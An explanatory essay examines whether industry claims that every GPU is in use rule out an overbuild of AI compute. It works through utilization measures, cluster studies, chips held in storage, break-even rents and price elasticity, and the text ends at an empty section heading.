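# Does Full GPU Utilization Rule Out an AI Compute Overbuild?

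## What does the claim that every GPU is in use set out to prove?

An accelerator is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, which suits it to the arithmetic behind modern AI. Most accelerators descend from the graphics processing units (GPUs) that draw the images in video games, and people in the industry call nearly all of them GPUs, including Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). AI companies use them for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which the trained model responds to users. Spending on these chips, and on the buildings and power equipment around them, has grown so fast since 2023 that investors and economists have begun to ask whether the industry is building more than it can ever pay for. Chip makers, cloud companies and many investors answer that every GPU is in use.

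### Who buys the chips and who uses them

NVIDIA sells more accelerators than any other company. In the three months to 25 October 2026, its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, 110% higher than a year earlier, out of total revenue of $115.8 billion.

Its largest customers are the hyperscalers, the few cloud and internet companies that build data centres on the largest scale. Four of them publish forecasts of their capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists forecasts of about $220 billion for Amazon in 2026, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta, a total of $720–740 billion. Not all of that buys accelerators. Google, for instance, put about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment and the rest into data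 centres.

Hyperscalers keep some of the chips for their own products. Meta, for example, uses them to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Hyperscalers also rent out many chips through their cloud businesses, competing with neoclouds, which are smaller companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out accelerators. The best-known tenants are AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which need computing both to develop models and to serve users. A single GPU can therefore show up in several companies' accounts. NVIDIA sells it to CoreWeave, CoreWeave rents it to OpenAI, and OpenAI uses it to produce answers for a paying subscriber or to run an experiment that no customer pays for.

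### The claim and its makers

The best-known version of the claim comes from Colette Kress, NVIDIA's finance chief, who told analysts on 19 November 2025 that "the clouds are sold out" (*Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025; the title uses NVIDIA's fiscal year). She said all the NVIDIA GPUs then installed were "fully utilized", including the older Ampere and Hopper generations and the newer Blackwell. Even A100 chips shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization, she said, and she credited CUDA, the software platform for NVIDIA's chips. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, spoke next. He brought up the talk of an AI bubble and said that NVIDIA saw "something very different".

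A few weeks earlier the investor Gavin Baker, who runs the fund Atreides Management, had used the same fact in a historical argument. He was speaking with David George of the venture-capital firm a16z at the firm's conference, and a16z's transcript is titled *Gavin Baker and David George on Positional Strategy in AI*. Baker had invested in technology through the crash of 2000, which he regards as a telecom crash. Companies then boasted of the fibre-optic cable they had laid, but cable carries nothing until someone buys the optics and switches for each end. By Baker's figure, 97% of the fibre in America was "dark", or unused, at the peak. "There are no dark GPUs," he said. He described the problem in large training runs as chips overheating from too much use.

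a16z released the recording on 30 October 2025 as Baker and George's *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025), and released it again in July 2026 as Baker and George's *Is AI a Bubble?* (2026). The claim has lasted just as well on earnings calls. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in late October 2026, "We still have demand that exceeds supply," as Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports. Microsoft had just lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, and the reason it gave was that outside companies were late in delivering capacity, which fits a shortage of supply better than a shortage of customers. Kress repeated her side of it on 17 November, five days after NVIDIA announced Huang's resignation. By then she was interim chief executive as well as finance chief, as Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings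 call without Jensen Huang*, recounts.

Kress, Baker and Hood described slightly different things. A cloud is sold out when customers have rented all its capacity, whether or not they use it. Baker's overheating chips are in heavy use. Hood's remark concerns customers Microsoft cannot yet serve, which makes it the most informative of the three about demand beyond the installed chips. Kress did not say in her prepared remarks which measure she meant.

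All of them also have something to gain from being believed, since NVIDIA sells the chips and Microsoft has to justify its spending to shareholders. But most serious doubters accept that the GPUs are in use. On the 2025 call CJ Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, noted that investors were anxious about how anyone would fund the build-out and what it would return, even though NVIDIA was reporting that every GPU was taken. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, yet shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 13% in a day. Slower growth in search advertising was part of the reason, so the fall doesn't only reflect doubts about data centres. But it does show that heavy demand for computing had not reassured investors about the returns.

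### What counts as an overbuild

An overbuild is capacity that will not earn back its full cost, including a normal return on the capital that its owners have tied up in it. Nothing in that definition requires the capacity to be idle. For a single accelerator the condition is

$$C > \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{R_t - K_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

*C* is the cost of buying and installing the chip, *R* is the income it brings in during year *t*, and *K* is its running cost for that year, mainly the electricity and upkeep the owner would save by switching it off. The rate *r* is the yearly return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk, and *T* is the number of years until the owner retires the chip. If the right-hand side is less than *C*, the owner would have done better not to buy the chip.

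Utilization has a place in this sum, but only inside *R*, which is the number of hours in use multiplied by what each hour earns. Suppose that a chip costs $50,000 with its share of the building, works every hour of every day for five years, and earns $10,000 a year after running costs. The owner gets exactly $50,000 back. At a required return of 10% a year, though, those five payments are worth only about $37,900 on the day of purchase, and the chip would have had to earn nearly $13,200 a year to be worth buying. This chip is part of an overbuild, and it never stood idle for an hour. (The numbers are invented. Whether real rents have that relation to real costs is an empirical matter.)

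By this definition, denying an overbuild means making a forecast, because most of the income in the sum has yet to arrive. The answer can also differ from one owner to the next. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, make this second point about the whole industry, which they divide into layers running from chips and data centres up to models and applications. They observe that a hyperscaler may have a strong balance sheet while a data-centre developer faces power shortages and doubts about how long its equipment will stay useful. In their treatment, whether capital spending pays for itself depends on those useful lives, on utilization and on what customers are willing to pay, so full utilization is only one of three things we need to know.

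An overbuild is also different from a bubble, although people argue about both under the same name. Wang and Chen define a bubble, in its narrower financial sense, as the part of an asset's price that expected future cash flows cannot justify. A bubble in this sense concerns prices, such as those of shares, while an overbuild concerns capacity. NVIDIA's shares could be far too expensive even if every chip it has sold pays for itself, or modestly priced even if the chips lose money for their buyers.

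Baker noted that the network-equipment maker Cisco had peaked in 2000 at 150 or 180 times its past year's earnings, against about 40 times for NVIDIA when he spoke. That comparison is relevant to a bubble in NVIDIA's shares but hardly at all to an overbuild of GPUs. His other figure, the return on invested capital of the largest listed buyers of GPUs, is much more relevant to an overbuild, which would eventually lower it. That return had risen by about ten percentage points since they increased their spending. However, it covers whole companies, including their search engines, shops and office software, and it measures returns on capital already in use. Baker said that it might slip the following year and called it an open question whether the much larger spending on Blackwell chips would pay off, though he expected it to.

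### How far busy chips are evidence

People use full utilization to argue that there is no surplus of computing today, that there will be none when the capacity now on order arrives, and that demand will last as long as the assets do. They often don't separate these claims. Only the third can rule out an overbuild, and only if prices are also high enough to recover the investment.

A fact is good evidence for a conclusion when it is much likelier if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Written with odds, the rule is

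$$\frac{P(\text{no overbuild} \mid \text{busy})}{P(\text{overbuild} \mid \text{busy})} = \frac{P(\text{no overbuild})}{P(\text{overbuild})} \times \frac{P(\text{busy} \mid \text{no overbuild})}{P(\text{busy} \mid \text{overbuild})}$$

Suppose someone initially thinks an overbuild is exactly as likely as not, and is 95% sure that chips would be busy without one. If that person also believes that chips would be busy in only 20% of overbuilds, learning that they are all busy should raise the probability of no overbuild from 50% to 83%. If chips would be busy in 80% of overbuilds, the probability should rise only to 54%. These percentages are illustrations, but they show that the disagreement is almost entirely about how often an industry that has built too much would keep its equipment running anyway, at least for the first few years.

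Baker's comparison with fibre implies that equipment goes unused in an overbuild. Fibre is his only example, and by his own description it is an unusual asset, because its owner has to spend more money before it can carry anything. The owner of an installed GPU has already bought nearly everything needed to run it.

There is strong evidence for the narrow claim that there is no surplus today. If customers wanted less computing than providers offered at current prices, some chips would be idle, and no hyperscaler would be reporting customers it could not serve. A provider with too many chips can fill them by charging less, but reports of unmet demand make it unlikely that this is happening in late 2026.

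Companies order chips and buildings long before they can switch them on, and full use of today's chips is weak evidence of how many more the market can absorb. But the claim is now old enough to check against what happened next. In November 2025, Muse asked Huang whether supply might catch up with demand within 12 to 18 months, and Huang listed the sources of growth without giving a date. Over the following year, NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre revenue rose from $51 billion to $107.6 billion, and Hood and Kress were still reporting a shortage at the end of it. That is better evidence than any utilization figure by itself, because a very large addition to supply did not leave chips idle. Anyone who inferred from full utilization in 2025 that the next year's deliveries would find customers was right.

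The next deliveries will be even larger. Kress said on the 2025 call that analysts expected the top cloud companies to make about $600 billion of capital spending in 2026. The four companies in Fitzgerald's tally alone will exceed that by more than $100 billion, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely for 2027. So the favourable record covers far fewer chips than are now at issue.

The assets have longer lives than any of these horizons. Google estimates about six years for servers and networking equipment and seven to forty years for data centres, so a server it installs at the end of 2026 has to earn revenue until about 2032. Kress's remark about the A100s is the most relevant part of the claim here. Those chips are still busy after six years, which contradicts any forecast that they would be scrap in three. But they stayed busy because demand grew faster than supply, which was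 itself growing very quickly. A chip from 2026 will stay busy as long only if demand does that again from a far higher base, and the A100s' record doesn't show how likely that is.

NVIDIA does not rely on utilization alone for its own forecasts. On the November 2026 call, Kress raised the company's growth forecast for its next financial year from 70% to about 75%. According to Eastmoney's Chinese account of the call, *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), she explained that NVIDIA had considered how much more it could supply, how long its customers' own demand would last, whether construction funding was in place and whether the data centres would open on time. Before shipping to some buyers with weaker credit ratings, NVIDIA also checks whether anyone has already committed to buying the computing once the site is running.

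## What is measured when a GPU is called fully used?

When Kress told analysts that every installed NVIDIA GPU was "fully utilized", she could have been referring to any of several measures. The same fleet can be at 100% by one measure and below 30% by another, so a utilization figure means little unless we know how it was calculated.

### From the purchase to the arithmetic

The widest measure is the powered share, the number of chips a company has switched on divided by the number it has paid for. A chip in a warehouse, or in a finished rack that has no electricity yet, lowers this share but does not affect the other measures.

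The leased share is the number of chips that customers have rented or reserved, divided by the total number the provider offers for rent. At 100%, the provider is sold out. If a customer reserves a thousand GPUs for a year and runs nothing on them, all thousand still count as leased.

Inside a tenant's cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns chips to waiting jobs. The allocation ratio is the share of the cluster's chips that are assigned to jobs. Cluster operators watch it closely. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes the scheduler that the Chinese telecom-equipment maker ZTE runs in its AI data centres, lists the ratio among its key metrics. Schedulers usually give each job whole chips, and no other job can use them until that job ends, even while it is still downloading its files.

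The duty cycle is the fraction of time a chip spends executing any work at all. NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, reports roughly this number as "GPU utilization", and it is the percentage most engineers see first. A GPU contains many separate compute units (an A100 has 108), and the counter records whether something is running, not how many units it occupies. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) ran an endless loop on varying numbers of units to test what the tool would report. A job that keeps one of the 108 units busy can still register as 100%. They therefore used another NVIDIA counter, which records the share of compute units at work. Most cluster studies now report this second figure, usually as "compute utilization".

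A compute unit counted as busy may still be waiting for data from memory. The strictest measure is therefore achieved arithmetic, the number of operations a chip performs per second divided by the most it could perform. No real program reaches 100%, because the maximum assumes that all data arrives exactly when the chip needs it.

Since each measure takes up where the one before it stops, multiplying them gives the fraction of a purchased fleet's possible work that actually gets done. Suppose that a cloud company has bought 100,000 chips (all the values are invented):

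| Measure | Formula | Value | Equivalent in fully working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered share | chips switched on ÷ chips bought | 80% | 80,000 |
| Leased share | chips rented or reserved ÷ chips switched on | 100% | 80,000 |
| Allocation ratio | chips assigned to a job ÷ chips leased | 90% | 72,000 |
| Duty cycle | time executing any work ÷ time assigned | 75% | 54,000 |
| Arithmetic rate while running | operations per second ÷ the chip's maximum | 40% | 21,600 |

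The company can truthfully tell investors that it is sold out, even though its switched-on chips are doing only 27% of the arithmetic they could do, and all the chips it bought are together doing less than 22%. If it switched on the 20,000 chips in storage and found no customers for them, its leased share would drop to 80% without any existing tenant leaving.

### What monitoring finds inside clusters

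Long queues and idle chips often occur together. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) reports that compute utilization averaged 19.8% over one week on a university cluster of 219 GPUs. A lack of work doesn't explain this, because short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes to start, longer than most of them took to run. The cluster's managers had split it among 12 groups with fixed monthly quotas. Users submitted work in daytime bursts that used up their group's quota, and the chips each burst had claimed then sat idle until the next one.

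Sheinberg and colleagues found much the same on a university cluster of 319 A100s, sampled ten times a second over ten days in autumn 2024. Compute utilization averaged 29%, although jobs that needed several GPUs waited a median of two days. Half of all jobs kept fewer than 5% of their compute units busy on average. Jobs that never used their GPUs took up only 2.8% of the reserved time, so most of the shortfall came from jobs that used their chips lightly.

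Two other studies from 2026 look at chips that a job holds but does not use. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of 756 GPUs in a large academic AI cluster every second for 31 days. They excluded jobs shorter than two hours to leave out debugging and interactive sessions. In the remaining jobs, chips were active for 61% of the time they were held. For 24% of the time no program was loaded, often because the job was still fetching a model, and for 15% a program was loaded but almost nothing was happening. The 61% isn't comparable with the 19.8% above, because Lei and colleagues counted a chip as active if any one of its signals rose above a low threshold (5% for the compute and memory signals) and ignored pauses shorter than five seconds. Their number is therefore much closer to a duty cycle.

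The other study, Zhang and Liao's *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026), analysed 40 million records of jobs that the Chinese company Alibaba had placed on its GPU machines. In 52.7% of them the job never became ready to run, meaning it never finished downloading its software, starting up and preparing to compute. A job that fails within a minute counts as much in that figure as one that hangs for a week. When Zhang and Liao replayed the records and weighted each job by the number of GPUs it requested, jobs of this kind held 43.6% of the cluster. Neither figure accounts for how long each job held its GPUs, so neither shows what fraction of Alibaba's GPU-hours was wasted.

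### How far this carries over to commercial fleets

A university cluster is a poor stand-in for OpenAI's. In the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, users requested a single GPU for 95% of jobs, and the departments of chemistry and of chemical and biological engineering accounted for 61% of the reserved time. Zeng and colleagues write that in clusters with tens of thousands of GPUs, jobs that need at least 256 use more than half of the computing time. A company that spends millions of dollars on one such job has good reason to pay engineers to speed it up. Lei and colleagues say their totals do not represent industry fleets, though they add that bottlenecks could be sharper in commercial clusters that specialize in one kind of work.

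Still, the published figures for companies are not dramatically higher. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 25% to 52% for production clusters. Zhang and Liao cite a review that puts utilization at Alibaba, SenseTime, Microsoft and others between 25% and 50%. They also cite Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud bills. It surveyed more than 23,000 corporate clusters and found average utilization of only 5%. These figures don't describe frontier training either. On one of Alibaba's platforms, for example, more than three quarters of tasks request less than a tenth of a GPU. The studies that Sheinberg and colleagues cite for low utilization date from 2019 to 2021, before chatbots changed how large clusters are used.

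The leading AI labs do not appear to publish a duty cycle for their fleets. The closest thing to one comes from an experiment by Lei and colleagues, who used five public records of user requests derived from services of OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Alibaba's Qwen. For 30 minutes per record, they sent requests with the same timing and lengths to a small open model on their own GPUs. Chips that had the model loaded but were doing almost nothing used between 7% and 65% of the energy, depending on the record. An idle chip draws less power than a working one, so the idle share of the time must have been larger. The experiment covered only inference, with one model, one type of GPU and a fixed number of chips, whereas an operator with many services can move chips among them as traffic changes. Baker's account of chips overheating in large training runs suggests that training keeps them much busier,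 but he gave no percentage.

So the best figure for the frontier labs is a wide range from a simulation of one half of their work. But the cluster studies establish more generally that people can queue for days for chips that are mostly idle. There can therefore be a shortage of chips to rent while a good deal of computing power goes unused.

### Chips that nobody has switched on

Amazon put NVIDIA racks in warehouses because some of its American sites lacked the power to run them, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), which relays a Business Insider story about internal emails. By October 2026 the technology press was calling these racks "dark GPUs", the phrase Baker used in 2025 when he said there were none. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of racks in August under an early-delivery programme, and then roughly $3 billion more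 each month. One Amazon team complained that nobody had a clear forecast of when they would all be installed. Amazon's spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice".

Ed Zitron, a writer and persistent critic of the AI industry, gave a much larger figure for the whole industry in September 2026. *Where're All The AI Chips?* (Zitron, 2026) estimated that more than $200 billion of GPUs were sitting in warehouses, and argued that speculative purchases explain almost all of NVIDIA's growth. Zitron based the estimate on construction in progress, the item in a company's accounts that records money spent on long-lived assets not yet in service. Once an asset is ready to use, the company moves it to another account and begins to depreciate it. Chips in storage belong in construction in progress, so a very large balance there could mean that many chips are in storage.

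The account also includes half-finished buildings, the transformers, generators and cooling equipment for them, and ordinary servers and network gear awaiting installation. *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* (Downing, 2026) gives some idea of the size of the buildings alone, since the census figure in its title leaves out servers and racks. If a data centre takes 18 months to build and the money is spent evenly, the average dollar is spent nine months before the building opens, so a steady $85 billion a year would keep about $64 billion in the account. The true amount is probably lower, because spending was 73% higher than a year before and much of it is recent. The figure also covers all builders in the United States, not just the hyperscalers, and leaves out construction elsewhere. Without a breakdown from the companies, an outsider has to guess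 how much of the rest of the account is GPUs.

Zitron's $200 billion estimate equals about five and a half months of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue, at $107.6 billion a quarter. Some delay between a chip's delivery and its first job is unavoidable. If every chip took three months, about $108 billion of them would be waiting at any moment, even with nothing going wrong. For Zitron's estimate to be right, the average delay across all of NVIDIA's customers would have to be nearly twice as long. That is possible, but the Amazon emails don't show anything on that scale. On the schedule in the emails, Amazon would have received about $11 billion of early racks by the end of October, so no more than that could have been waiting for installation.

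Zitron's evidence on Microsoft is stronger. Working with the *Guardian* and a source who knew Microsoft's GPU capacity, he counted about 2.2 million chips, worth around $50 billion and drawing about 2 gigawatts. He admits that he couldn't tell whether the count included chips set aside for OpenAI. Bloomberg later reported a similar figure, with only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of capacity centred on AI chips. This is good reason to think that Microsoft runs fewer GPUs than its spending might suggest, but it doesn't show how many it has in storage.

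Zitron had also made the argument from electricity in *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, an earlier issue of his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. He calculated that NVIDIA was selling about 1.6 gigawatts' worth of GPUs every quarter, while only about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity had opened in all of 2025. The second number is his own estimate, and outside estimates of capacity can be far off. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, used satellite images to check a widely quoted estimate that about 5 gigawatts of the American capacity due in 2026 was under construction, and found more than that at the two largest hyperscalers alone. That check covered unfinished sites, so it doesn't refute Zitron. He himself complains in another issue, *Where Are All The Data Centers*, that there is very little reliable information about data centres in progress.

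Kress spoke only of installed GPUs, so chips in storage could not make her statement false. They do weaken the evidence from the following year, when NVIDIA's data-centre revenue doubled and the shortage persisted. NVIDIA's revenue rises when it sells a chip, but the chip doesn't compete for tenants until its owner turns it on. Some of the chips behind that doubling have not yet been turned on, and limits on power and buildings will affect when they are. I would put the amount well below Zitron's figure, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

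### A hyperscaler with computing to sell

Meta had no cloud customers in early 2026, so the chips it kept for itself were not counted in any company's leased share. On 1 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Meta had more of these chips than it needed. Griffin and Wagner, in *Meta building cloud business to sell excess AI compute*, wrote that Meta was planning a business to sell access to computing power and AI models. Reuters relayed the story the same day in *Meta building cloud business to sell excess AI capacity, Bloomberg News reports*. Deutscher (2026), in *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services*, noted that sources had also told CNBC that Meta would sell capacity it did not use itself. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, confirmed on 9 July that the company was exploring the idea, as Dina (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg*. The story therefore holds up,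 although it described a plan rather than sales.

Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) treats the plan as a sign that too few people were using Meta's own models. That may well be right, but it doesn't imply a market-wide surplus. TechRadar's *Meta cloud computing business definitely on the table* reports that Zuckerberg said in May that outside companies came to Meta almost every week asking to buy computing "at some premium to what we've bought it at". If both are right, Meta overestimated its own needs but could sell the excess because other companies were short of computing. Selling it would be much harder if several hyperscalers overestimated their needs at the same time.

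### Spare capacity or friction

The industry's claim rests on the leased share. "Sold out" means that the chips are leased, and Hood's unserved customers are people who want to lease and can't. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has described its Trainium2 accelerators as "largely sold out" and said that customers had already reserved a significant chunk of Trainium4, about 18 months before it would be widely available. A reservation for a chip that doesn't exist yet involves no computing. Kress's "fully utilized" sounds stronger, but duty cycles are recorded in the monitoring logs of owners and tenants, and none of the clusters above comes near full compute utilization. Her phrase can safely be taken to mean only that every installed chip is assigned to someone.

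This is the right thing to measure for the owner's income, since a tenant pays rent for idle hours too. Low duty cycles still matter, because tenants may need fewer new chips if they can get more work out of the ones they already rent.

Some idle time would be expensive for any manager to remove. Lei and colleagues found that 48% of the idle spells in running programs followed data transfers between the GPU and its host computer, and another 17% followed network traffic. Users also send requests in bursts, so a service that responds quickly at busy times needs GPUs that sit idle at quiet ones. When Lei and colleagues packed requests onto fewer GPUs so that the others could idle, they saved energy but responses became substantially slower. Large training jobs also leave GPUs idle, because the scheduler can't start a job until all the GPUs it needs are free at once.

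Better management could recover the rest, and the amounts look large. In simulations on records of real jobs, Wang and colleagues' scheduler reached an average utilization of 70.6%, mainly by lending idle quota to other groups and letting compatible jobs share a chip. In their replay, Zhang and Liao cut the share of GPUs held by jobs that never became ready from 43.6% to 27.2% by changing only the order in which the scheduler admitted jobs. Labs that already tune their clusters have less to gain than a university does, but even a modest rise in duty cycle, from 75% to 90%, would yield 20% more work in the invented fleet above without any new chips.

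Shortage probably causes some of the slack. Tenants who fear they won't be able to get GPUs next month have a reason to keep idle ones today, and Zhang and Liao cite a study of Alibaba's clusters that lists over-reservation by users among the causes of idle GPUs. Nobody has published evidence of how much the big labs do this. To the extent that they do, part of the leased share reflects expected scarcity rather than a need for computing. Those tenants would give chips back once they stopped expecting a shortage and their contracts allowed it, even if their workload stayed the same.

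## Can there be too many chips while every chip is busy?

There can be, because the decision to run a chip comes after the owner has already paid for it. Before buying, the owner compares the expected rent with the chip's total cost. Afterwards, only the running cost depends on whether the chip runs. Under what economists call the shutdown rule, a business keeps operating as long as the price exceeds the cost it would avoid by stopping. A GPU owner will therefore rent out a chip at any price above its running cost, which is far below the price that would have justified buying it. A surplus of chips lowers rents first, and chips go idle only when the rent has dropped almost to the cost of electricity and upkeep.

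### What it costs to keep a chip on

Published estimates put the cost of hosting a GPU at a few tens of cents an hour. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *GPU Cloud Economics Explained*, an article for SemiAnalysis, estimate that an eight-GPU server costs $1,871 a month to host and $7,025 a month in capital, or about $0.32 and $1.20 per GPU per hour. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, a guide from the venture-capital firm Wing, puts hosting for a rack of 72 newer GPUs at $12,000 to $34,000 a month, or $0.23 to $0.65 per GPU per hour. These figures can include rent for data-centre space, which a neocloud owes until its lease ends even if it turns off every server, so the cost it could avoid by turning them off is lower.

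Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, models a one-gigawatt data centre owned by a hyperscaler. The summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion to build it and $0.9 billion a year to operate it. Including a return on the $38 billion, the annual cost is about $8.5 billion, of which operating costs are about 11%. Electricity makes up roughly $0.6 billion of the $0.9 billion, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 14% extra for cooling and other overheads, and an average load of 71%. Some of the rest, such as property tax, would continue after a shutdown. Even if rents fell 85% below the level that pays for such a site, its owner would lose less by leaving the chips on than by shutting them down.

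This weakens Kress's claim about the six-year-old A100s. An old chip that is still running earns more than its running cost, but it may not have earned back its price. A shortage of power makes the A100s slightly better evidence, because an owner who needs electricity for new racks has a reason to retire old ones. But many old buildings cannot take the new racks. Alderson, in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, notes that NVIDIA's B200 needs liquid cooling, so a data centre designed for air cooling needs a complete refit first. Retiring an A100 in such a building may not make room for a newer chip.

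A version of the same rule applies to companies that keep chips for themselves. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a cost analysis of ways to power data centres, argues that a company should rent out a chip whenever tenants would pay more than its least valuable internal job is worth. The market rent then equals the value of the least valuable GPU-hour the company uses itself. When rents fall, the company can justify jobs that were not worth running before, such as a longer experiment or a slightly better ranking of advertisements, so the chips stay busy with less valuable work. Meta's plan to sell spare computing fits this reasoning, since outside companies were offering Meta more than it had paid for that computing.

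### The rent that pays for a chip

The break-even rent is the hourly rent at which a chip covers its running cost, its purchase price and a normal return. Take the earlier $50,000 chip, again as an illustration, with its five-year life and required return of 10% a year. If it costs $0.40 an hour to run, the break-even rent is

$$p^* = 0.40 + \frac{50{,}000}{8{,}760}\times\frac{0.10}{1-1.10^{-5}} \approx 0.40 + 1.51 = 1.91$$

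The last fraction is the capital recovery factor, the share of the purchase price that the owner must earn each year to recover that price and make the required return. Here it is about 0.26, compared with the 0.24 that Epoch AI uses for servers. The formula assumes that the chip works all 8,760 hours of the year. At any rent between $0.40 and $1.91, the chip was a bad purchase but its owner should still rent it out, so an overbuild can exist while every chip is busy.

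These numbers are close to real ones. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the cost to a hyperscaler at about $250,000 for a server with eight H100s (the main chip of the Hopper generation), including storage and networking, and at $3.9 million for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, or roughly $31,000 and $54,000 per GPU. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* uses full hourly ownership costs of $1.17 for an H100, $1.86 for a GPU in that Blackwell rack and $2.31 for one in the rack's successor, from a July 2026 pricing survey.

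The break-even rent depends much more on the chip's useful life than on the price of electricity. It rises to $2.70 if the illustrative chip lasts three years and falls to $1.57 if it lasts seven. In Epoch AI's model, extending the life from three to seven years cuts the annual cost of the whole site from $13 billion to $7 billion. The formula also assumes that the rent never changes. If the rent falls steadily until the fifth year's is half the first year's, it has to start at about $2.53 for the chip to break even. *$2 H100s*, a 2024 article by Cheah, the co-founder of an AI inference company, makes a similar assumption about falling rents. Cheah found that an owner who paid $50,000 for an H100 needed about $2.85 an hour to match the stock market and would lose money below $1.65.

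### How much extra capacity it takes

The effect of new chips on the rent depends on how strongly customers respond to price. A common way to write this is

$$Q = A\,p^{-e}$$

*Q* is the number of GPU-hours that customers want at rent *p*, and *A* is the size of the market. The price elasticity *e* is roughly the percentage by which *Q* rises when the rent falls by 1%. Suppose that every chip is busy at a rent of $2.40, which is the spot rent that *Speed-to-Power* uses for an H100. Capacity then grows to *M* times its starting level, while *A* grows to *D* times its own. If owners keep every chip running, the rent becomes

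$$p = 2.40\left(\frac{D}{M}\right)^{1/e}$$

This holds until *p* reaches $0.40, when owners begin to switch chips off. If capacity grows and *A* does not, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity *e* | Extra capacity that brings the rent down to $1.91 | Rent with 50% more capacity | Capacity at which chips start to go idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | $1.07 | 2.4 times the original |
| 1 | 26% | $1.60 | 6 times the original |
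| 2 | 59% | $1.96 | 36 times the original |

When *e* is 1, customers spend the same total on computing however many chips there are, so adding chips spreads that sum over more machines. With 50% more capacity, the illustrative chip earns about $10,500 a year after running costs, a return of about 1.7% a year instead of 10%. When *e* is 0.5, the chip earns back only $29,200 of the $50,000 in five years of full use. The surplus at which chips start to sit idle is many times larger than the surplus that makes them unprofitable.

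Alderson uses high utilization to distinguish AI from the telecom boom, but accepts that companies may build too early. If they build for 50-fold growth in demand and get 30-fold, he argues, the chips will still serve customers and the surplus will just take longer to fill. With *M* = 50 and *D* = 30, the formula gives a rent of $0.86, $1.44 or $1.86 for the three elasticities in the table. All three rents are above running cost, so owners could fill the chips without waiting, but they are below break-even, so owners would lose money.

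Waiting out a surplus also costs more when an asset has a short life. If a surplus holds the rent at running cost for the illustrative chip's first two years, the chip must earn about $3.18 an hour in the remaining three to reach its 10% return. A cable that lasts decades can recover from two lean years much more easily. Alderson expects such a correction to bring two or three years of financial pain, so his disagreement with people who fear an overbuild may be smaller than the comparison with telecoms suggests. Mihaljevic, an investor writing about the same companies, expects them to squeeze their own margins because they will prioritize keeping expensive equipment busy.

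Orders for new chips would fall long before the old ones went idle. Someone who expects to earn $1.60 an hour shouldn't buy a chip that needs $1.91 to break even, but anyone who already owns one should run it. NVIDIA's sales could therefore drop sharply while every GPU it had installed was in use.

### How strongly buyers respond to price

No good estimate of *e* exists for GPU-hours. The published estimates, which run from about 0.8 to 1.1, are for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. They come mostly from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Some overstate how much total demand responds to price because they measure how readily customers switch between sellers of the same model, which is easier than deciding to use more AI. OpenRouter's customers are also the segment of the market most sensitive to price and capability,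 according to Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, since large enterprises with negotiated contracts buy elsewhere.

The elasticity for GPU-hours is probably lower still in the short run, because rent is only part of the price of a token. If rent makes up half the price and sellers pass on every saving, a 10% fall in rents lowers token prices by 5%, so demand for GPU-hours responds about half as strongly as demand for tokens. But an AI lab that buys computing for research on a fixed dollar budget buys twice as many hours when the rent halves, which is an elasticity of 1. A range from 0.5 to 1 therefore seems reasonable for a surplus that arrives within a year or two. In that range, 12% to 26% more capacity than the market needs is enough to push the rent below break-even.

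Over several years the response may be larger, as companies find uses for cheaper computing, but the growth figures don't show how much larger. Zhang and colleagues report that weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the price of output of a given quality fell by about 70% a year. If falling prices caused all the growth, the elasticity would be about 3. But models also became more capable in those years, and OpenRouter was a young company winning customers. Those changes belong in *D* in the formula.

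Some customers hardly respond to price. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading tokens as a commodity, ranks buyers by their sensitivity to price, from independent developers, who are very sensitive, through consumer chat services and business software to robots and medical systems that need answers continuously. The paper includes no measurements, but its reasoning is sound. As less sensitive customers become a larger share of the market, a given change in supply moves prices more, as it does in electricity markets.

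### Surpluses that filled up by getting cheaper

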